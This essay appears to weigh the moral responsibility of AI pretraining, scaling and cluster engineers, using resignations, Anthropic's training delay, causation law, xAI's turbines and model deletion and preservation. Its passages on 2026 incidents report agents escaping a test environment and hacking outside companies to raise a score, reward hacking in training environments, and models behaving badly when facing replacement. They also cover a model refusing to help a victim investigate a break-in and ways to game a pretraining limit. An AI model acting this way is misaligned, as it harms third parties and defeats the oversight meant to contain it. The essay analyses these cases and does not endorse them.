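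A familiar case helps to answer the first complaint. When a passenger collapses on a plane with one doctor on board, the doctor has a duty that nobody else has. Few people would call this a penalty for going to medical school. The duty exists because a person needs help that only the doctor can give, and it implies no criticism of her unless she fails to help.

An engineer who trains a successor makes her own work less necessary, but the training is itself a contribution. If the project is wrong, she has made it harder to stop. Lepora and Goodin's theory requires judging her at the moment she decides to teach, so she can't escape responsibility by pointing to her low centrality afterwards.

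The comparison with the doctor fails because the engineer may face a much larger sacrifice. The doctor's duty lasts an hour or so, while critics of the labs sometimes ask engineers to give up a career. Talent shouldn't give other people an unlimited claim on someone's life. A reasonable duty would require the specialist to use the influence she already has in her position, with no more sacrifice than she can bear. It would require more only as the danger became clearer and her action more likely to work. We can judge that likelihood partly from past cases in which people in her position withheld or redirected their labour.

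### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years in pretraining research, nearly all of it at OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and that staff must stay for six months before they can keep any of their shares. He therefore left with none of his Anthropic shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's stock market debut ten weeks later raised $81 billion and was the largest ever, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

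In the posts announcing his decision, Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because the work was "happening anyway", or use the moment "to call for different conditions", but he did not ask them to resign. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

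Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, counted more than 150 million views of the claim within two days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million.

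Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with getting three senators with very different views on AI to support the same legislation. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of New York's City Council invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of the big AI companies.

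His rare skill probably explains little of this. Geoffrey Hinton, a far more eminent researcher, had left Google in 2023 to give a similar warning. Lichtenberg thinks timing made the difference, since by September 2026 more than 70% of Americans in some polls opposed having a data centre built near them. He also suggests that the post may have set off an availability cascade, in which a claim, true or false, seems more plausible because people keep hearing it.

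Losing Coxon after four months probably did little to Anthropic's pretraining. His influence came from speaking out, which an engineer who is easy to replace can also do. A specialist should have the advantage of knowing things that outsiders don't, but critics found his posts disappointing in this respect. Forlini complained that they contained no documents, named no incidents and proposed no law. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. Forlini also thought the lack of detail may have made it easier for colleagues to say they were uneasy without having to prove misconduct, and several of Anthropic's safety researchers did publicly support Coxon.

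Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project makes a useful comparison. Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, so he no longer had that reason to stay, and he left on Christmas Eve. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled that security officers had suspected him of being a Soviet spy and that he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

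The project tested its first bomb less than seven months later. Rotblat was a capable scientist among thousands of staff, and because he stayed silent, his example could not persuade any of them. He had more effect later, when he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Both he and Coxon could withdraw their own labour from a project but could not stop it that way, and they could help other people only once they spoke openly.

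### 1,171 signatures

Two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies acted together without leaving their jobs by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down. Lichtenberg reports that the statement followed an incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment.

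The number of signatories who work on training is unclear, because the list gives job titles instead of teams, and some people give only their employer. But several clearly have great influence over training, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist for AI.

These people gave up little by signing, since the statement doesn't commit them to anything, including withholding work. Signing still counts as a use of collective ability on Young's account, because each signatory learns that many others share the worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

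Some of the signatories later did so. In November, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits on pretraining loss and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a lab could cheat on such a limit. Perplexity, a form of loss, becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to a token that then appears. A company could therefore build an extremely capable model that never produces the letter Z, and it would get the worst possible score on any text containing that letter. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, and an auditor would have to read the training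 code and data to find them. Pretraining engineers are among the few people who could do this. Their rare skill therefore gives them a special reason to help design the checks and to report cheating, a duty that the duty not to contribute doesn't already cover.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced the clearest redirection of this labour on 30 November 2026. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens from the same teams had already been moved indefinitely in recent months. Amodei did not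 say how many came from pretraining.

The delay could get longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January. But smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and be using its compute for post-training, as it would have done anyway. A reply argued that after such a public statement, someone would blow the whistle on a sham. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too, including the reassignments. The reassignments are better evidence that the pause was real than its date is, since a company that only wanted to look careful would have kept those people where they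 were. Investors didn't seem to mind either way, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News.

Anthropic's leaders made this decision, and there is no good evidence that their engineers forced it. Coxon's resignation and the July statement may have added to the pressure, but so did a series of incidents in which models appeared to evade human instructions. The case does show how much more power leaders have than engineers. One announcement by a chief executive moved more people out of frontier work than all the well-known resignations of the previous three years. Miller's capacity principle therefore puts the heaviest duty on people like Amodei.

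### Two to three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that delaying the training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and adds that it is probably slightly too low.

The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. The group uses it to compare when AI would reach a given level of ability with and without a delay. Since nobody knows the right settings for the model, the group reports the middle one from a wide range of possible outcomes.

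The effect is small because the delay stops one training run and leaves research going. During the six weeks, researchers keep finding better methods, using the AI models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they have learned since November. The main loss is that the next model arrives later and so helps with research later. A simple calculation shows how little that could amount to. Suppose the next model would have made research 6% faster. Going without it for 42 days then costs

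42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

The 6% is illustrative, chosen to match the group's result, but it shows why postponing a run doesn't postpone a capability by the same amount. About 94% of the six-week delay disappears. Amodei's claim that research will recover much less than the full delay can still be true of the next model's release date, even if later and more dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

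The same modelling gives a larger effect for Anthropic's other promise, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that keeping this promise would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. These effects aren't quite comparable with that of the training delay, because a waiting period applies to every new model and the training delay happens once. But the comparison suggests that slowing the use of AI in research matters more than slowing any single training run.

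These results come from a model that nobody can yet check against events, and its makers favour a much longer pause than Amodei does. The estimate also covers only the delayed run and leaves out the 100 or more people who changed jobs, whose moves may slow capabilities research as well as speed up safety work. It doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time either. If six weeks of work stopped a spy from copying the weights, the delay would have been worth far more than three days.

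### One engineer, and many

The estimate is discouraging for an engineer who hopes to slow AI by refusing to work on a training run. Suppose that her departure would set one run back by a week, which is a lot for one person. If the effect is proportional, dangerous capabilities arrive later by

2.5 days × (7 / 42) ≈ 0.4 days

or about ten hours. She might cost the lab a great deal of money, and a rival might overtake it, without buying the world even a day. If the duty to use a power depends on how much good it would do, her duty to leave for this reason alone is weak. Her reasons for not taking part in something reckless are unaffected, since those concern what she does herself.

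An engineer with a rare skill might do more good with it in another job. Someone who could delay a training run by a week could instead spend years making weights harder to steal or faults in a model's behaviour easier to detect. Whether she should do that at the lab or elsewhere depends on where she would have real authority. If she stays for this reason, she should be able to point to such work, because she hasn't redirected her skill if she is still doing exactly what she did before.

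Engineers can cause a longer delay by acting together, but its length depends on which work stops. If every pretraining engineer at one lab refused to start a run for six weeks while all the other researchers carried on, they would repeat Anthropic's delay, and dangerous capabilities would arrive two or three days later. If everyone at every frontier lab stopped both training and research for the same six weeks, those capabilities would arrive nearly six weeks later, a delay about 17 times as long. New chips would keep accumulating during the pause, so the labs would then make up some of the lost time.

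Pretraining engineers could not slow progress by themselves. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI that matches the best human researchers. During a pause in pretraining, new methods that researchers had found but not used would also accumulate, and a lab that broke the agreement, or a thief, could use them to catch up quickly. A group that wanted to slow progress would need the reinforcement-learning teams and the people who look for better methods, as well as those who run the clusters.

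It would also need people in other countries. Amodei puts American labs no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones in most cases, so American engineers acting alone could gain months at best. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. On that view, engineers acting together can help most by making an agreement possible, which means telling governments what they know and showing how to verify that everyone is keeping to it. Amodei also wants coordination, but he considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

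Small acts can also have a larger effect when several people with scarce skills make the same demand. Amodei says that rivals take notice once "a few candidates" recruited by Anthropic have named the same safety practice. A single recruit would look like an exception. Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want. An engineer with several job offers can avoid that problem by naming a practice she would really change jobs for. This takes one honest sentence, so the complaint about penalising talent is weak here, and someone who has that choice and is worried about the risks has little excuse for keeping quiet.

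## How many decisions stand between a training run and harm?

Other people must make several more decisions before a newly trained base model can defraud anyone. Proximity, in Lepora and Goodin's sense, depends on how many decisions and chance events remain before the wrong occurs. That number varies with the job and the wrong, and events in the summer of 2026 showed that it can be very small.

### Counting the steps

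Consider wrong B first, in the form of a fraud that a customer commits with a released model. After the pretraining run ends, five things still have to happen:

1. Post-training produces a model skilled enough to help with the fraud.
2. The lab's staff test the model and use it in their own work, and either miss the danger or accept it.
3. Executives release the model.
4. A customer decides to commit fraud with it, or gives an agent a task that the agent carries out by fraud.
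5. The safeguards fail and the victim pays.

Training-systems engineers, who keep the run going, are five steps from the fraud. Pretraining and scaling researchers are usually six steps away, because they do most of their work before executives approve the run. Cluster engineers are seven steps away, because the lab must also choose to train a frontier model at the site rather than use it to serve customers or rent it out.

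Wrong A is the reckless training itself, so the distances are much shorter. Training-systems engineers carry out the training, so no further decision separates them from it. The researchers are one step away, because the run must still be approved, and cluster engineers are two steps away.

If, for illustration, each step has a probability of 0.8, the chance that five steps all happen is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, and the chance that two steps both happen is 0.8^2, or 0.64.

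| Job | Steps to wrong A | Chance of wrong A | Steps to wrong B | Chance of wrong B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineer | 2 | 0.64 | 7 | 0.21 |
| Pretraining researcher | 1 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Scaling researcher | 1 | 0.80 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Training-systems engineer | 0 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.33 |

The expected contribution falls in proportion. If a harm would cost its victims $1 million, someone two steps away contributes to an expected loss of $640,000, and someone five steps away contributes to about $330,000.

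The number of decisions between a training run and harm matters only if it changes how likely the harm is. If a lab replaced one release decision with votes in three committees, its engineers would be no further from the harm unless the committees sometimes blocked a release.

The calculation also treats the steps as independent, and at a real lab they aren't. A lab in a hurry will probably test less, release sooner and skimp on safeguards. Imagine that half of all labs are careless and let every step happen, while the other half stop each step four times in ten. The average for a single step is still 0.8, but the chance of all five is

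(0.5 × 1^5) + (0.5 × 0.6^5) ≈ 0.54

which is well above 0.33. An engineer who knows that their own lab is one of the careless ones can claim no distance at all.

The probability of the customer's decision should also be estimated separately. If 100 million people use a model and one in a million wants help with a fraud, about 100 will try. Nobody can predict which customers will try, but at least one is practically certain to. Raising the probability of that step from 0.8 to 1 increases the training-systems engineer's figure from 0.33 to 0.41.

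### When someone else chooses freely

Many people think that a later choice matters apart from its effect on the odds of harm. *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, describes someone who throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, the smoker caused the forest fire that follows, but if the flames are about to die out and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. On their account, a free, deliberate and informed act by another person who means to do the harm breaks the causal chain. Lawyers call this an intervening act.

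Accepting the idea shows respect for the stranger as someone who makes his own decisions. It also protects everyone else, because without some such limit, anyone who made, sold or taught something would have to answer for whatever strangers chose to do with it.

Few of the five steps are intervening acts in this sense. A post-training engineer who improves a model's writing doesn't intend a fraud, and neither does an executive who rushes the model's release to win customers. Only the fraudster acts freely, knowing and intending the result. Hart and Honoré's principle therefore gives engineers a good defence against the claim that they caused the fraud. It helps them much less if the training run was reckless, because a run can be reckless even if nobody intends harm.

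Engineers can still bear some responsibility for harm that depends on someone else's later choice if they foresaw that choice. In an English case from 1948, *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief had acted freely, but the decorator still had to pay, because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out. By the same reasoning, someone else's crime is a poor excuse for engineers whose job is to prevent it, such as those who control access to a cluster.

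Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, consider a developer who builds an AI tool that looks for weaknesses in computer systems and gives it the best safeguards available. The user later replaces the model inside the tool with a more capable one, which gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could have anticipated. The developer is still part of the cause, but Happe and colleagues think this unpredictability weakens the case for blame.

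They contrast this with a stricter proposal from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, under which everyone who causally contributed to a harmful outcome bears full responsibility by default, regardless of intent. The default can be overridden, and lack of foresight seems a good reason to override it. Otherwise the developer would be as responsible as someone who had removed the safeguards on purpose.

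In this example, pretraining engineers supply the more capable model that defeats other people's safeguards. They may not know which safeguards will fail, but they can expect the new model to be more capable, since that was the aim. They also have evidence of misuse. The abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish, which Happe and colleagues review, describe people using models to develop malicious software and write phishing messages.

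A maker does not deserve serious blame just for foreseeing that somebody will misuse a product. Knife makers know that a few of their knives will end up as weapons. Their defence is that knives are useful, most buyers are harmless, and the makers have no special dealings with the buyers who aren't.

### Twitter v. Taamneh

American law protects many general services in a similar way. In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that they had knowingly let ISIS recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms. A 2016 law allows such claims against anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by knowingly giving substantial assistance.

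In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a family's claim that social media companies had aided an ISIS attack. The court accepted that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they were playing some role in its activities. But liability required knowing and substantial help with the attack itself, and the court called the companies' relationship to it "highly attenuated". The family had not alleged that the gunman or ISIS planned the attack on the platforms, or that the companies treated ISIS differently from their billions of other users. Their main complaint was that the companies had failed to remove ISIS. The court considered creating a platform no more blameworthy than creating email or mobile phones.

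The court still allowed that a helper could be liable without knowing every detail of the crime. It took its framework from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman kept accounts and typed letters for the sale of goods her partner stole as a professional burglar. When he killed a man during a burglary, the *Halberstam* court held her liable for the death, although she had played no part in it, because her steady help with a criminal business made her partly responsible for its foreseeable consequences. Under this framework, stronger evidence of knowledge can make up for less help, and vice versa.

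An engineer who helps train a general model for millions of customers is much more like Twitter than like the burglar's bookkeeper. A fraud victim who sued that engineer for aiding and abetting would probably lose, because the engineer never dealt with the fraudster, didn't want the fraud to happen, and worked on something that nearly everyone uses lawfully.

The comparison with *Taamneh* is weaker for a model that can do much of the dangerous work itself, because the product is then much more closely connected to the crime. Twitter carried messages that other people had written, and nobody claimed that the gunman needed it. If a criminal without technical skill uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the model may supply nearly all of the skill.

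Frost Brown Todd's *Supreme Court Defines Limits of Social Media Company Liability* explains that the court also left open the possibility of liability for a provider that offers a routine service in an unusual way or sells something especially dangerous. The court's example was a drug distributor that mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. Selling a model with strong hacking skills to a customer whose conduct looked criminal might fall under this exception. But most of the blame would go to the people who approved the sale, since pretraining engineers don't choose the customers.

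An article in Lawfare points out that the court's reasoning depended on the companies' passivity towards ISIS, not on whether they were passive in general. They had designed their recommendation systems and run them for profit. Similarly, an engineer can work hard on a model and still be indifferent to any particular criminal who later uses it, so the contrast between passive platforms and active engineers is only partly right. The engineer's active work matters more if making the model was itself wrong.

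*Taamneh* is about helping with someone else's wrong, so it has little to do with wrong A, where the engineers who run the training job are co-principals and the people endangered may never suffer an injury they could sue over. The case concerned one statute, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that Justice Jackson wrote separately to stress the limits of the decision. The case shows that distance can defeat a legal claim against a helper, but people can deserve moral blame for things that no court would punish.

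### Harm before release

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Until recently, most discussions of misuse assumed that a model had to reach the public before it could hurt anyone.

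Anthropic reported two incidents late that month. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), Anthropic said that the model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation despite evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says that no harm resulted.

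These incidents happened without a release, a customer or a criminal. After pretraining, this kind of harm takes only two steps: post-training leaves a model that will break the rules to finish a task, and the test environment fails to contain it. If each step has a probability of 0.8, the chance of both is 0.64, almost twice the figure for the fraud.

The absence of a criminal also matters under Hart and Honoré's principle, because nobody outside the lab freely chose to do harm. The model's action is closer to the breeze than to the stranger with the petrol. Happe and colleagues ask whether agents that select their own targets might have some of the freedom that moral responsibility requires. Even if they do, a lab could hardly excuse itself by blaming an agent it had built and was supposed to contain.

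People still made important decisions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) says that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic and OpenAI also both named their reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem, since a model rewarded for high scores can learn to cheat to get them. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that the agents were seeking a score rather than following a longer-term plan. This puts the post-training teams and the testers closer to these incidents than the pretraining engineers, who supplied much of the underlying ability but not the tendency to cheat.

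Cluster engineers are closer to harm than their job suggests, because the cluster's network helps contain the model. According to Nolan, Anthropic has since cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI has added monitoring that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pause the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

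Each new control adds another step between the model and the outside world. If the automatic pause worked only half the time, it would cut the chance in the example from 0.64 to 0.32, roughly the same as the chance for the fraud. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

Safeguards can also hinder victims. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the Anthropic model it preferred refused to help because of cybersecurity restrictions, so the company switched to a model whose weights anyone can download.

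OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-ins, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Pausing training as well as testing makes sense because in reinforcement learning a model acts while it is still learning, so a similar accident could happen during training, before any formal test. There might then be only one step between harm and the work of the engineers who keep those training jobs running.

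### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The fumes from a data centre's own turbines can harm people, and they are the same whether the chips are training a dangerous model, a harmless one or one that fails. The engineers who install and run the turbines are therefore fewer decisions away from this harm than any of their colleagues are from a fraud committed using a model.

xAI's first large cluster, Colossus 1, is in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. For months the company ran as many as 35 gas turbines there without pollution controls before the county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, according to Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. A local board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, as the Tri-State Defender reported. The company told the television station WREG that it had taken the temporary turbines out of service and was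 running only those that the permit covered.

The current dispute is about Colossus 2, whose turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines would not need permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than 12 months. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026. It alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the turbines can together generate at least 495 megawatts, and that the NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

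The turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help form smog, along with up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. These are the plaintiffs' figures, from *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. According to the same page, the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. By June there were 57 turbines, according to court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and residents had brought a separate lawsuit over the noise.

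The federal government has taken xAI's side. The court refused a Justice Department request to end the case on 19 October. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department also filed a claim for a declaration that it can end the lawsuit.

On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines did not count as mobile under the relevant rules. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that her ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law.

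Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven in March. The state's permit board upheld that approval after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The lawsuit over the earlier turbines continues.

An engineer who installed turbines in 2025 can reasonably deny knowingly breaking the law, because the state regulator had said that no permit was necessary. That defence doesn't cover the health risk to neighbours, which is the same with or without a permit. The permit process matters morally because it lets regulators demand cleaner equipment before anyone breathes the fumes. Running the turbines without a permit removed one of the few decisions that could have prevented some of the harm.

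A permit also doesn't make the pollution harmless. The NAACP cites a study that estimates the health damage from the permanent turbines at $30 to $44 million a year, or about $0.7 to $1.1 million per turbine if spread evenly over all 41. xAI argued that the plant would bring jobs, lasting economic growth and power for further AI development, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines* (2026). Those benefits may be large, but many go to people who live far from Southaven.

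Executives and senior power engineers bear more responsibility than the technicians because they chose the site, the equipment and the schedule. Engineers at other companies may also contribute. Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2, so an Anthropic training-systems engineer who starts a computing job there adds to the demand for electricity but had no say in how xAI generates it.

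## Can trained weights and built clusters be undone?

Being several steps away from a harm is a weaker excuse if nobody can undo what the early steps produced. Lepora and Goodin therefore also grade a contribution by its irreversibility, or how far it locks in later steps towards the wrong. Pretraining, scaling and compute engineers leave behind weights, clusters and know-how, some of which are much easier to get rid of than others.

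### Permanent harms and permanent contributions

A contribution can be permanent even if the harm isn't. If someone publishes a method for forging concert tickets, the venue can refund every cheated buyer, but nobody can make the method secret again. The reverse also happens. Someone who lends a gun to a man planning a murder can demand it back at any time before the shot, even though the death would be permanent.

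Extinction would be worse than almost any other harm partly because nobody could recover from it. Its permanence is therefore part of how bad the wrong is, and has no bearing on whether a particular engineer's work locked anything in. A critic can easily count the permanence twice by also using it to raise the engineer's contribution. Suppose extinction has a badness of 100, which already includes its permanence, and a fully responsible engineer's contribution is 0.2. Leaving shared purpose aside, Reagle's equation gives 1 × 100 × 0.2 = 20. If the critic doubles the contribution to 0.4 because extinction is permanent, the score rises to 40, although the engineer has done nothing more. A higher figure might be fair for a different reason, for example if the lab had published the weights and nobody could withdraw them.

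Irreversibility also comes in degrees, because people may fail to undo a step that they could undo. If there is a 50% chance that anyone notices a danger in time, and a 60% chance that those who notice are able and willing to act, then there is a 30% chance (0.5 × 0.6) that they reverse the step and a 70% chance that it stands. If an estimate of proximity already includes these chances, using them again here would count them twice.

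### Deleting a model

A lab that holds every copy of a model can delete them all, but it first has to find them, including the many checkpoints left by a training run. Other companies may also hold copies of the finished model. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their own cloud services, so Anthropic would probably need their help to erase it.

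Companies have deleted models on government orders. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first required this in 2019, according to *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), the law firm Mintz's history of the practice. It told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete any algorithms that came even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. The reasoning was that a company should not profit from such data or anything built with them. Cambridge Analytica had already gone out of business by then, so the order could do little except keep others from using what was left.

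The FTC accused Everalbum, which ran a photo app called Ever, of turning on face recognition for most users without asking and of keeping photos and videos from people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the company agreed to delete those photos and videos and, within 90 days, the models it had developed from users' uploads. In January 2022 the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported that it had destroyed the models. Mintz takes this report as proof that such orders work, but it was the company's own account, and an outsider would struggle to rule out a forgotten copy.

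Later orders applied to other kinds of wrongdoing. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a face-recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The proposed settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any models derived "in whole or in part" from them. At a frontier lab, every post-trained version of a model derives from the same base model, so a court that found fault with the pretraining data could use similar wording to order the lab to destroy them all. The legal paper *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that regulators and litigants in other countries have also begun to ask for this remedy.

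The FTC may be losing interest in ordering deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", although it remained an option. A settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match the same day required no deletion, and neither did a $10 million settlement with Disney. None of the companies in these cases was a frontier lab. A regulator trying to destroy a model that cost billions of dollars and had millions of users would face much more resistance.

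### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A lab can also disable a model without deleting it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

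The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

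Anthropic then trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate at over 99%. On 26 June the government let a selected group use Mythos again. The group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

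The order took effect at once and left the engineers' work intact. As long as a lab keeps a model's weights on servers it controls, it can end public access within a day and restore it just as easily. Officials and executives made every important decision in those 19 days. Pretraining engineers neither released nor withdrew the model, so they can take no credit for how easily it was withdrawn, even though that ease reduces their contribution to later misuse.

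However, withdrawing a model doesn't undo what users have already done with it. Anyone who used Fable to find a vulnerability during its first three days still knew about it after the model was withdrawn. Companies also find it harder to withdraw a model voluntarily once many people depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back.

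### Keeping retired models

Labs regularly retire old models because keeping them all running costs too much. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as Anthropic exists, to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

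Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers need old ones for comparison. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and the company thought models might have interests of their own.

Häggström, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that these reasons add up to a considerable case, but objects that keeping the weights could be reckless. A lab might discover, months after release, that a model can help people make biological weapons. The lab would have to shut the model down quickly, and if it kept the weights, a spy could steal them or the model might copy itself out of the lab. He thinks this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve weights. He also rejects preserving models to avoid provoking them, because a developer who has to worry about angering a model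 should never have deployed it.

One reader suggested keeping a dangerous model on a computer with no network connection, so that researchers could study it for a limited time before deleting it. That would preserve most of the scientific value, but Anthropic's published promise to keep model weights makes no exception for dangerous models and sets no date for deleting any.

The longer a lab keeps weights, the more chances a thief has to copy them. If the risk of theft were 2% a year, the chance of losing a model within 20 years would be

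1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Most models would be far less dangerous by then, because better ones would be common and defenders would have adapted. A model that could explain how to make a weapon might be an exception. Under the policy, the weights that engineers trained will probably outlast the product, although the lab could delete them at any time.

### Published and stolen weights

When a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. Nobody can recall them after that, because every copy is perfect, works without the lab's servers and can produce more copies. Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, copying it takes

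810 × 8 = 6,480 seconds
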